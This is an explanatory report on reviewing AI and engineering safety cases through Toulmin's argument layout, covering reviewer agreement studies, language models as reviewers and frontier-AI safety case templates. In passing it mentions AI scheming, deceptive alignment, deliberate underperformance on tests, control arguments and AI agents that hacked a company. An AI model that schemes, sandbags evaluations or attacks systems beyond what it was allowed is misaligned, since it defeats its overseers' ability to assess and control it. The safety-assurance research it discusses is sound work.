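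The experimenters later published the study in a journal under the same title, with the authors in a different order (Adelman, Lehner and colleagues, 2007). According to the abstract, readers also found templates with more parts easier to understand and rated them higher for soundness.

This correlation should worry anyone who wants developers to submit safety cases in this form. All the templates for one article described the same flawed argument, so the number of filled boxes was no indication of how sound the argument was. The fuller templates may have been clearer summaries, but readers may also have treated the template as a checklist and given credit for completeness. If so, a developer could improve a reviewer's opinion of an argument by splitting its evidence into more boxes.

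Cheikes and colleagues conclude that blank templates with minimal training will probably not be adequate. They think more training and more prescriptive templates might work better, but suspect that analysts would dislike them. They kept the training short because analysts had said they would not use a method that was hard to learn. Safety case reviewers may accept more training, since reviewing arguments is their job and a single review can take weeks. Because the training was minimal, the experiment is a poor guide to what skilled reviewers could do with the layout, though it may be a good guide to what happens when a company gives its board a template to fill in.

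### Experiments with diagrams

A reviewer is more likely to see Toulmin's parts in a GSN diagram than in a blank template. In his York doctoral thesis, *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, Selviandro (2021) compared GSN with symbols he had designed for SACM, the exchange format for assurance cases. People who had just learned a notation received a safety argument as a table and drew it as a diagram from memory. They scored one point for each correct symbol and one for putting it in the right place, and Selviandro scaled the totals to a maximum of 100.

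The 69 GSN diagrams had an average score of 68, and the 68 diagrams in the new notation had an average score of 59. Neither notation was noticeably faster. The difference in scores is about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. Selviandro reports a p-value of 0.03, but his published means and variances give that figure only for a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test gives about 0.07. The new notation was his own and scored lower, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias in its favor.

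Practice may have mattered about as much as the notation. Each person drew the argument twice, once in each notation. The group that used GSN second scored 75 with it, while the group that used GSN first scored 60.

The task in this experiment was very different from reviewing a safety case. Participants had to remember which shape meant "goal" and which meant "strategy", and they could get full marks for drawing a diagram correctly even if its argument was bad. Both notations were diagrams, so we can't use the comparison to judge whether either is better than prose.

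Experiments in neighbouring fields have compared diagrams with other formats, with mixed results. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students understood the risks in security risk assessments better from tables than from icon-based diagrams. By contrast, *On the Effect of Using SysML Requirement Diagrams to Comprehend Requirements* (2014) reports two experiments, with 87 students in Italy and Sweden, in which including diagrams in a requirements document had a statistically significant effect on comprehension.

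These findings are compatible, because the first is about replacing tables with diagrams and the second is about adding diagrams to text. Reviewers who receive a GSN diagram together with the documents behind it are closer to the second situation. But all these experiments measured comprehension, which is only the start of reviewing an argument. A reviewer could correctly explain that M's developer relies on a comparison with apprentices without asking whether apprentices are the right comparison.

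In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Chris Hobbs, of the software company BlackBerry QNX, ran an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the arguments that authors write. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Hobbs cites the experiment as some evidence that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because an author using GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe.

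His company kept the GSN diagram for the 2018 certification of its operating system but added eliminative argumentation, so engineers also recorded every doubt they could think of. According to Hobbs, this uncovered more than twenty problems that earlier safety cases had missed, thirteen of which led to formal requests to the certification body for time to fix them. For example, programmers had always said that they followed the rule on publishing the results of an automatic code check. When someone asked whether they could think of a time when they had *not* followed it, some said that people did not always publish new results after revising the code.

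The number of real problems found in a real product is a much better outcome measure than ratings or drawing scores. However, Hobbs had no comparison group, and another careful review of the same product might have found some of the problems anyway. If the method did help, the benefit may have come from how the engineers phrased the question. That phrasing requires neither a diagram nor Toulmin's six parts, although it is similar to asking "Unless what?"

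### Looking for faults in real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two of the researchers independently read three published safety cases and marked every piece of reasoning they thought was faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on a final list.

One safety case concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. One reviewer marked 15 fallacies in its nine pages of GSN, and the other marked 18. Of the 29 different fallacies they found, only four were on both lists. Part of the gap arose because the argument repeated the same poor inference many times, and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few while the other marked every instance. Apart from that type of fallacy, the two reviewers had no findings in common.

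Many of the faults were the kind that readers should find by asking Toulmin's question, "How do you get there?" For instance, one claim in the case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Three of the four statements supporting this claim were only assertions that somebody had specified various aspects of the training, which doesn't mean the specification was any good.

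The reviewers found far fewer faults in a case for storing radioactive waste under Switzerland, which was written as 22 pages of bulleted prose. Their final list for it contained only two fallacies, and both reviewers thought it was the most convincing of the three cases. It may have been the best argument, or the prose may have hidden faults that a diagram would have revealed. The study wasn't designed to distinguish these explanations and can't, because the notation and the argument changed together. Distinguishing them would require giving reviewers the same argument in both forms.

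### An experiment that would test the layout directly

A controlled experiment should start with a safety case in which the experimenters have planted faults. They would give the case, with all its supporting documents, to experienced reviewers and count how many of the planted faults each reviewer found.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of faults. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) argue that it makes little sense to ask whether safety cases have any effect, because the money spent on them could have gone to other safety work. Habli and colleagues want researchers to test rival explanations of how safety cases help or fail to help. The same reasoning applies to Toulmin's layout, since a reviewer who spends a day filling in a template could have spent it on something else.

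Experimenters could randomly assign reviewers to three groups, with equal time for training and review. One group would review the case in their usual way, another would use Toulmin's six parts, and the third would be told only to list every way the claim could be false. If the third group did as well as the Toulmin group, the benefit would come from looking for flaws, and reviewers wouldn't need the template.

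Different faults would help to show whether the template works mainly as a checklist. For model M, the planted faults might include the following:

| Part | Planted fault | Would a check for blank parts catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | The case gives no reason to move from apprentices to beginners. | Yes, if the reviewer treats this as a separate step |
| Rebuttal | The case lists no exceptions. | Yes |
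| Grounds | The test report covers an earlier version of M. | No |
| Backing | The study compares real attacks with network exercises, but M's tests are short puzzles. | No |
| Qualifier | The case says "very probably" on the strength of one short run of tests. | No |

If the Toulmin group found more of the first two faults but no more of the others, the template would only be helping reviewers notice empty boxes. If the group found fewer of the others, reviewers would probably be accepting what a box contained just because it was filled in.

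The experimenters should also give every group a case with no planted faults. Otherwise, the method that produced the most complaints would look best, even if most of the complaints were wrong. The scorers should not know which group each reviewer was in, and they should give credit for genuine faults that the experimenters did not plant.

An experiment like this would need many more people than MITRE had. Suppose the case contains ten planted faults and reviewers find four on average, with a standard deviation of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one fault between two groups, the experiment would need about 64 reviewers in each of its three groups, or 192 in all. It could use fewer if everyone first reviewed another case in their usual way, so that the analysis could allow for differences in skill. If scores on the two cases had a correlation of 0.5, about 48 reviewers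 in each group would be enough. Having each reviewer try every method in turn would reduce the number further, but it would be risky because someone who has learned to ask for a warrant can't easily stop asking.

With enough reviewers, the experimenters could also vary who fills in the template. In the MITRE experiment, readers filled it in themselves, and any benefit may have come from that effort. When a developer submits a safety case with the six parts already filled in, an external reviewer has less of that work to do. The reviewer may then have more time to check the quality of each part, or may see that every part is filled in and find no reason to object.

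## How far readers agree when they label or grade the parts

Toulmin's parts help a developer and a reviewer understand each other only if both mean the same things by them. *Between-reader agreement* is how far different people give the same label or grade to the same material. *Within-reader consistency* is how far one person gives the same answer when asked again. Poor consistency limits agreement, because a reviewer's grades will not reliably match anyone else's if they change from week to week.

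The MITRE volunteers listed anywhere from 1 to 22 grounds for the same article. That range is some reason to expect poor agreement, but measuring agreement requires comparing readers' labels item by item.

### Allowing for chance

Suppose two reviewers go through 100 sentences of the safety case for model M and decide whether each one is a warrant. Each finds ten warrants, but only four are on both lists.

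| | Reviewer B: warrant | Reviewer B: not a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: warrant | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewer A: not a warrant | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 sentences, which sounds good. But few sentences are warrants, so two people who each picked ten sentences at random would agree on about 82 of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers filled:

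κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce. Kappa corrects for chance because raw agreement can be high even when a reviewer doesn't look for warrants. Someone who labelled nothing a warrant would agree with reviewer A on 90 sentences, two more than reviewer B did, but would have a kappa of 0.

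*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two readers. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. One version of alpha also accounts for where each reader thinks a part begins and ends. A widely used scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though the people who proposed it admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

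### Labelling the parts of web arguments

Detailed figures on how far readers agree about Toulmin's parts are available for online arguments. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) had people label the parts of arguments so that they could train software to find them. The texts covered disputes in education, such as homeschooling and prayer in schools.

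One group of researchers first tried Toulmin's six parts on 40 comments and forum posts, then changed the scheme. They dropped the qualifier because the writers did not say how probable their claims were, and the warrant because the writers almost never stated one. They added *refutation*, for a writer's answer to a rebuttal. Since backing no longer had a warrant to support, they redefined it as personal experience and other facts that make the whole argument more credible.

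Three annotators attended two training sessions and each spent 35 hours labelling. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the last batch of texts, which they labelled after they had practised and the instructions were final.

| Part | Comments and forum posts | Blog posts and articles | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Grounds | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Backing (new meaning) | 0.48 | −0.03 | 0.31 |
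| Rebuttal | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Refutation | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| All parts together | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

The annotators agreed fairly well about claims and grounds in short texts, but in blog posts and articles, which averaged about 700 words, overall agreement was barely better than chance. That figure is rough because the batch contained only 16 of these longer texts, but it suggests that two reviewers may divide up a long prose safety case differently.

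Much of the disagreement was about whether a passage belonged to the argument. When one annotator labelled a word as part of a rebuttal, another gave it the same label 32% of the time and no label 27% of the time. For refutations, the figures were 13% and 40%. A GSN or CAE diagram removes this kind of disagreement because the developer has already put every part of the argument in a box, but a reviewer may still disagree with the type of box the developer chose.

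The annotators also disagreed about how finely to divide a text, with one marking two grounds where another marked a single longer one. They had trouble telling refutations from grounds too, because both support the writer's position. In "Some people claim X, but Y", Y is a refutation, but it becomes grounds if the writer leaves out the first half. Similarly, M's developer could present the check that M tried its best as either an answer to a rebuttal or another reason to believe the claim.

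These figures can't show whether warrants are the hardest part to identify, because the annotators weren't asked to look for them. Nor do the figures for backing show how hard it is to identify backing in Toulmin's sense, because the annotators used the word differently. Of the parts they did label, rebuttals and refutations had the lowest agreement across all texts. However, only 8% of the texts contained a rebuttal and only 4% also contained a refutation of it, so a few disagreements could lower these figures considerably.

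The decision to drop the qualifier also looks doubtful because Habernal and Gurevych later found that about a third of the claims on homeschooling were hedged, with words such as "probably" or "in some cases". The writers put these qualifiers inside the claim, which is also where most safety case notations leave them.

Other annotation studies suggest that agreement depends on the type of text as well as the number of labels. Habernal and Gurevych list two studies that labelled only claims and premises and measured agreement with the same version of alpha. Alpha was 0.72 for student essays, which usually have a predictable structure, and 0.40 for German web pages.

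They also cite education researchers who have used Toulmin's parts to code classroom discussions and online debates between learners. Several of these researchers simplified or adapted the layout first. Their work shows that people can apply some version of it, but two coders might still apply it differently.

"Pushing Toulmin Too Far" (Newman and Marshall, 1991) applied Toulmin's layout to a case before the US Supreme Court. Habernal and Gurevych count it among the works that criticise the vague boundaries between grounds, warrant and backing, and record no agreement figure for it. Hitchcock's sorting of 50 arguments in *Toulmin's Warrants* suggests the boundaries are clearer, but he had no second reader. Warrants may well be the hardest part to identify, but the evidence is mostly the experience of people who tried to use the layout.

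### Grading the same argument twice

A reviewer also has to judge how good each part is. Cyra and Górski used their student experiment both to test how consistently people do this and to adjust their grading scales. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology, who had a good background in logic and attended a two-hour lecture on the method.

Each student received five simple examples of one type of argument. The student graded the warrant in each example, then graded the conclusion ten times, each time with a different set of grades for the premises or supporting arguments. Each student then repeated ten of the 50 conclusion grades, chosen at random.

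The table shows how far the students' answers moved, in steps on the two scales. A change from "high" to "very high" confidence is one step. The figures are root-mean-square differences, so a few large changes count for more than many small ones.

| Type of argument | Students | Repeat, confidence scale | Repeat, decision scale | Student against rule, confidence scale | Student against rule, decision scale |
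|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 8 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Complementary | 10 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Necessary and sufficient | 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The repeat columns measure how consistent each student's own answers were, rather than agreement between students. The students were much more consistent than random guessing, which would give differences of about 2.4 steps on the six-level confidence scale and 1.6 on the four-level decision scale.

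But a difference of one step on each scale can double the belief in a premise. In the earlier example, the reviewer graded M's effort on the tests "with high confidence tolerable", which gives a belief of 0.4 with evenly spaced grades. One step up on both scales is "with very high confidence acceptable", which gives 0.8. A reviewer who is no more consistent than these students could therefore move from one grade to the other without learning anything new.

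Actual consistency may be worse, because the table covers only 24 of the 31 students. Cyra and Górski excluded one for cheating on the repeats and others for leaving answers out. They also excluded students whose answers were clearly unreasonable, such as accepting a conclusion with high confidence after firmly rejecting its premises. These exclusions make sense when the aim is to adjust a scale, but they make the results a poorer guide to how consistent an ordinary group of assessors would be, since a company can't count on spotting and excluding unreasonable assessors.

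The last two columns compare the students' grades with those calculated by the combination rules. Cyra and Górski call this "accuracy" and say it is about as good as the data allow because it is similar to the students' own consistency. That seems too generous, because the difference between a student's two answers includes random variation from both, while the difference between an answer and the rule includes it from only one. If the variation is random, a rule that matched every student's settled opinion would differ from their answers by about 0.7 times as much as their repeated answers differ from each other. For alternative arguments, that would be 0.73 steps on the confidence scale instead of 1.06. The extra difference could come from students who disagreed with each other or from a rule that didn't reflect how they reasoned.

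Cyra and Górski also adjusted the scales to fit the same answers they then used to measure accuracy, so a new group of students would probably match the rules less well. The repeats covered only the conclusions, and the published consistency figures don't include the grades students gave each warrant.

### Finding the same faults

Reviewers of real safety cases mostly list faults rather than grade the parts. Greenwell and colleagues had two reviewers independently list the faults in three published cases. On the case for flying aircraft closer together, only four of the 29 faults were on both lists. The reviewers agreed somewhat more on a case for managing all of Europe's airspace as one system, where one marked ten faults, the other marked eight, and four were the same.

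Both reviewers noticed that the airspace case bases its claim that the whole airspace is safe on the safety of each region, but doesn't cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. A CAE side-claim about decomposition should expose this mistake. Both reviewers may have caught it because it has a recognisable form.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten, or 40%. If the second reviewer found 40% of all the faults, and marked eight, there are 20 in total. Together the reviewers found 14, which would leave six undiscovered. The estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that everything they marked was a real fault. Neither is likely to be quite true, so the estimate supports only the general conclusion that two reviewers with little overlap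 have probably missed some faults.

The overlap was small mostly because the reviewers noticed different things, not because they disagreed about what counts as a fault. According to the published tables, they dropped only one item after comparing notes on all three cases, from the case for storing radioactive waste. Each accepted the rest of the other's findings, though one may have deferred to the other. If the agreement was genuine, a second reviewer is useful because they find faults the first one missed.

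Greenwell and colleagues used the results and five general lists of fallacies to compile a taxonomy of 33 fallacies for safety arguments. They left out emotional appeals and deliberate deception, which they assumed safety cases would not contain. They sorted the rest into eight groups, shown here with invented examples for model M.

| Group | Example for model M |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | M is harmless because it has no harmful abilities. |
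| Diversionary arguments | Thirty pages about M's training distract readers from the single test. |
| Fallacious appeals | Other developers use the same test suite. |
| Mathematical fallacies | The developer reports a score from eight tasks to three decimal places. |
| Unsupported assertions | Nobody has shown that M can help attackers, so it cannot. |
| Anecdotal arguments | Two beginners tried M and got nowhere. |
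| Omission of key evidence | The developer tested each stage of an attack but never a whole attack. |
| Linguistic fallacies | "Attack" means a real break-in in the claim and a puzzle in the test report. |

The groups differ from those in an existing scheme, which divides fallacies into irrelevant premises, unacceptable premises and insufficient evidence. Greenwell and colleagues found that many faults did not fit only one of those categories, because an author could often repair an "irrelevant" or "unacceptable" argument by adding evidence, which suggests that the evidence was insufficient. Similarly, two reviewers of M could agree that the study of network exercises fails to support the warrant about puzzles but disagree about whether it is irrelevant or insufficient. Their agreement that the support fails matters much more for a release decision than how they classify the failure.

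The two reviewers did their marking before the taxonomy existed, so their results don't show whether it helps people agree. In the 2005 version of the work, Greenwell and colleagues demonstrated the taxonomy on the same three safety cases they had drawn on to develop it, which isn't a fair test. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters instead of fallacies.

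### Language models as reviewers

In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues wanted software to help with reviews because manual reviews take a lot of expensive expert time. A language model can also review the same case many times at little cost, so its consistency is easy to measure.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, for a lane-keeping system, a pain-relief pump, a messaging server and part of a self-driving car. Each model applied the four stages of Kelly's review procedure separately, with three styles of prompt and five runs of each, which made 960 reviews in total. In every review, the model scored the case from 1 (no change needed) to 5 (totally flawed).

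The models gave similar average scores, mostly around 3, but seldom agreed about particular cases. Yu and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa for each combination of review stage and prompt. The twelve values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative.

This is poor agreement, though the figures may make it look worse than it is. Each value covers only four assurance cases. Fleiss' kappa also treats scores of 2 and 3 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5. On the first stage with the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 was a full point harsher than GPT-4.1 on average. If one model always scored a point higher than another, their scores would never match, even though they ranked the cases in the same order. An analysis that allowed for close scores and for each model's severity would be more informative.

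Yu and colleagues had no reference reviews to compare the models with, because none were publicly available. Two of the researchers therefore agreed on guidelines, and one of them rated all 960 reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. The table shows some of the average ratings, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. "Guided" means that the prompt set out the steps of the review and included a worked example. The last two columns are for guided reviews at Kelly's final stage, where the reviewer criticises the argument.

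| Model | All ratings, plain prompt | All ratings, guided | Criticism: informativeness | Criticism: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 1.20 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 1.20 | 3.55 |

Guidance clearly helped, but partly because the prompt told the models to describe each issue and suggest a remedy, which is close to what "informative" meant. The gap between the last two columns is more revealing. The models explained their criticisms of arguments very well, but the criticisms were moderately useful at best, so a company's board could easily mistake a detailed review for a good one.

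These ratings also depend on one person's judgement. The paper gives no figure for how closely the two researchers agreed or how consistently the second rated similar reviews.

Some of the models' mistakes were factual errors. The pump's safety case used the same label for two goals, one about overdose and one about underdose. Gemini reported that both lacked support, but only the overdose goal did. All the models sometimes overlooked goals that the author had left unfinished, and none reliably listed every duplicated label. They also criticised cases for relying on documents that the models had not been given.

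DeepSeek-R1 produced a more promising doubt about the self-driving case, which used the same testing logs to support one goal about design and another about operation. The doubt was that the logs might not cover both. A human reviewer would want to follow this up, but neither a person nor a model could tell whether the doubt was justified without reading the logs.

### Agreement and being right

Studies of this kind often measure software against a *reference*, a set of labels that the researchers treat as correct. Habernal and Gurevych made theirs by majority vote among the three annotators and settled some remaining differences by discussion. A program that matched this reference perfectly would label the texts as most of those annotators did and repeat any mistakes that most of them made.

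Reviewers can agree with each other and all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose three people review M's safety case, read only the developer's summary of the backing study, and all accept it. If a fourth reads the study, sees that it covers network exercises instead of puzzles, and rejects it, the review improves even though agreement falls.

A researcher can establish the right answer in advance for some faults. For example, anyone can count the duplicated labels in the pump's safety case and check how many a reviewer found. Establishing whether the backing for a warrant is good enough is much harder, because the experts who would supply the right answer may disagree too.

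None of these studies asked two people to identify the warrants and backing in a real safety case, or to grade them independently. Greenwell and colleagues came closest, with two readers and real cases, but they were looking for faults and did not set out to measure agreement. None of the studies compared reviewers' grades with how safe the system later proved to be.

A regulator or AI developer could collect some of the missing data during ordinary reviews. Two reviewers would each fill in a record for every part of the argument before discussing it, and someone would calculate their agreement separately for "Is it there?" and "Is it good enough?" This would test Holloway and Wasson's expectation that answers about an argument's form do not vary between assessors. If the reviewers disagreed about where the warrant was, they would need clearer definitions. If they disagreed only about whether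 it was good enough, they would instead need more evidence from the developer or a clearer standard for how much is enough.

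## What AI developers state and leave out

Reviewers can't compare their judgements of a warrant that the author never wrote down. Much of the published material on safety cases for AI systems consists of proposals, sketches and templates, and researchers have begun to sort and count what is in them.

### Counting claims, arguments and evidence

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified the contents of 112 papers, from a collection that ends in August 2025. They searched four digital libraries and followed citations from nine starting papers, then checked the references of the papers they had kept from the libraries. This produced about 3,100 results, most of them irrelevant. At least two researchers checked each decision to keep or drop a paper. They scored the remaining 123 papers for quality and relevance and dropped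 the 11 that scored below 2 out of 5.

Their summary table lists the papers that explicitly use each type of claim, argument and evidence, and separately lists those where Lee and colleagues inferred it. Counting the entries for claims and arguments gives these totals:

| Type | Meaning | Explicit | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: assertion-based | The system is safe, or as safe as another one | 33 | 6 |
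| Claim: constrained | The system is safe within stated limits | 26 | 4 |
| Claim: capability-based | The system is safe because its abilities are restricted | 19 | 5 |
| Argument: demonstrative | Layers of safeguards together meet the safety criteria | 38 | 3 |
| Argument: normative | The developer followed recognised standards or guidelines | 22 | 44 |
| Argument: risk-based | A risk analysis gives an acceptable result | 17 | 6 |
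| Argument: causal | The developer has found and dealt with the causes of failure | 17 | 4 |
| Argument: capability-oriented | The system is contained, or unable or unwilling to do harm | 12 | 1 |
| Argument: comparative | The system is no worse than a baseline | 9 | 5 |

(The explicit totals include seven papers that Lee and colleagues added separately. The types overlap by design, so one paper can appear in several rows.)

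Test results and other empirical evidence appear explicitly in 42 papers, about twice as many as risk models and simulations, the next most common type. Evidence about a model's internal workings appears explicitly in only six.

Lee and colleagues conclude that AI safety cases most commonly use empirical evidence to support a conditional claim. The counts support the conclusion about evidence, but the conclusion about conditional claims is less clear. More papers make claims without specific conditions than make claims limited to set operating conditions, and many papers make both.

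Which type of argument is most common depends on whether inferred uses are counted. Demonstrative arguments lead normative ones by 38 papers to 22 among explicit uses, but normative arguments lead by 66 to 41 when inferred uses are included. Lee and colleagues therefore judged that 44 papers were in effect arguing from conformance to a standard without saying so explicitly. They warn that such inferences leave room for bias. They describe a cross-check of which papers to include, but don't mention a second person classifying the contents or give an agreement figure. Given how often annotators disagreed about web arguments, another team might well have drawn different inferences.

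The choice of papers also limits what readers can infer from the counts. The search terms included CAE, GSN and "structured argument", so the search partly explains the finding that authors widely use the CAE structure. The criteria also excluded most grey literature, where companies tend to publish their own safety documents.

Lee and colleagues describe recurring faults that are more useful to a reviewer than the totals. Authors often argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without saying what assurance the baseline had. This supports the claim that the system is safe enough only if the baseline was safe enough, so these authors have left out a warrant. Many also don't say whether their evidence is independent, recent or reproducible. At most 10% of the papers link their claims to monitoring after release, although systems and the tools around them keep changing.

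The classification has no separate category for warrants, qualifiers or rebuttals, so it can't show how often authors state them.

### The cyber inability template

Readers can examine a template to see what it prompts authors to write. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body, wrote an early and detailed CAE template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They chose an inability argument about cyber attacks because they considered inability arguments the simplest and best understood, and because developers were already relying on them, often without spelling them out. Model M's argument has much the same form.

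The author starts by claiming that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and splits this into claims about conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the author lists *risk models*, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the system lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The author then chooses *proxy tasks*, such as hacking puzzles, to stand in for the real activity, decides how to run them and reports the results. The side-claims are that each list of risks is comprehensive and that the tests and their conditions are representative of the real world.

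| Part | What the template provides | What the author must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A chain of claims, from overall cyber risk down to a test score | The deployment setting and an acceptable level of risk |
| Grounds | Places for results from several kinds of test | The tests and the scores |
| Warrant | Side-claims about completeness and representativeness | Reasons specific to this system |
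| Backing | A prompt for expert input or baseline experiments | Enough of it to justify the choice of tasks |
| Qualifier | No element for confidence, but a procedure for revising the case | How sure the developer is |
| Rebuttal | A defeater element | The doubts that matter for this system, and responses to them |

The case from Goemans and colleagues has no element for confidence, and it also deliberately omits a numerical risk threshold, which they think would suggest more rigour than current methods can provide. They leave the acceptable level of risk to someone outside the case, who has to weigh the risk against the system's benefits.

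The template would probably have helped M's developer. Goemans and colleagues list both automated tests and human uplift experiments, in which people attempt the tasks with the system's help. Together, the results should show that the system cannot help an attacker perform at the level of a higher tier. M's developer has only automated scores, so following the template carefully would have meant either explaining how those scores rule out help for beginners or running the experiment.

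Another step is still easy to accept without much thought. The author is supposed to test the easiest risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to pose a high risk elsewhere. This warrant assumes that a system without the simpler abilities probably lacks the more sophisticated ones too. That assumption seems safer for people than for AI models, which sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard.

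Goemans and colleagues call the template a proof of concept and say that some of its claims could turn out to be false. Researchers have since sketched other kinds of argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists 13 documents from this line of work, including sketches based on controlling a model that might misbehave, safeguards against misuse, and tests for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind has also written an inability case for scheming, and Anthropic has published sabotage risk reports.

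Developers have needed these alternatives because they can no longer plausibly claim that every model is incapable of cyberattacks. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developer of such agents would have to argue that it can contain them or that they won't attempt the attacks they are capable of.

### A critique from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where GSN originated. They argue that researchers on frontier AI have borrowed the name and notation of safety cases but left out much of the engineering that goes with them. Their own summary of the reasoning they criticise looks a lot like a Toulmin layout:

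- **Fact:** People have used safety cases in safety-critical settings.
- **Premise:** Those settings provide techniques that can be translated to frontier AI.
- **Conclusion:** Developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.
- **Condition:** If nobody translates the relevant techniques, the premise becomes irrelevant.

In Toulmin's terms, these are roughly grounds, warrant, claim and rebuttal. This layout makes the weak point easy to see, but the rebuttal applies only in part. AI researchers have adopted notations, side-claims and defeaters, so the criticism that they left out important techniques is better supported than the criticism that they adopted none.

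According to Feakins and colleagues, the biggest omission is the system's history before release. In most of the AI literature, the case that a finished model is safe to deploy rests on tests that found no unacceptable behaviour. In aerospace, by contrast, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not only because it passed its tests. A safety engineer would therefore expect M's developer to explain what it did during training to limit dangerous abilities, who decided that this was enough, and how it will monitor M until it withdraws the model.

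They also leave out an explicit risk management process. In established practice, the developer identifies hazards, eliminates those it can, reduces the others and records the risk that remains. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept it. In Britain, the usual standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. For M, this would mean recording that deliberate underperformance is unlikely, who accepted the remaining chance of it, and why they didn't investigate further.

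Feakins and colleagues also found a specific fault in the cyber template. The claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyber attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Goemans and colleagues explain in their text that nobody can test for attacks that don't resemble known ones, so the developer should monitor for them after release. The evidence is that the developer monitors adequately, would revise the safety case if it found a new risk, and would respond effectively.

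A structural check can find this kind of fault. The unstated warrant is that the developer would notice and stop a novel attack before it did serious harm. Even if that is true, the evidence would support a claim of limited damage, not a claim of no risk. The warrant may also be hard to defend. In the confidence exercise described earlier, researchers put the chance of detecting any novel attack within a day at 48%. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer can't effectively take a model offline after releasing it for anyone to download.

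Feakins and colleagues present their own GSN argument, in which a developer controls each hazard during development, deployment and use after release. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but it covers only two hazards: deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence comes from published research, not from the records of a particular system. They offer the argument as an illustration, so this doesn't invalidate it, but they show only where evidence about a system's history would go, not that a frontier developer could produce enough of it.

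Some of this criticism was already accepted in 2024, when Goemans and colleagues noted that decisions before deployment, such as whether to train a model, also need assurance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that the focus should be on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as support for their view, since a good safety case should collect evidence about risk throughout development. But someone who dislikes organizing evidence under the claim "the system is safe" might also object to York's version.

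### What OpenAI now asks its teams to write

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines on reinforcement learning, a stage that the cyber template didn't cover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

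*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail. The safety case should cover alignment training (teaching the model to behave as intended), containment and live monitoring. The table sorts the reported requirements under Toulmin's parts. OpenAI does not use these labels, so this sorting is an interpretation.

| Part | What OpenAI asks for | What the reported guidelines leave open |
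|---|---|---|
| Claim | An argument about the risk of starting or continuing a run | How much risk is too much |
| Grounds | Reviews of training data, results of attacks on the sandbox, tamper-proof records | What results would be good enough |
| Warrant | Coverage of alignment training, containment and monitoring | Why the three together make the run safe enough |
| Backing | Continual testing of the safeguards, and access for auditors | Why the tests are a good guide to a real failure |
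| Qualifier | A plan to pause runs if a new problem could invalidate the case | How confident the team must be |
| Rebuttal | A "dissent report" and a reply from the training team | Who decides whether the reply is adequate, short of a veto |

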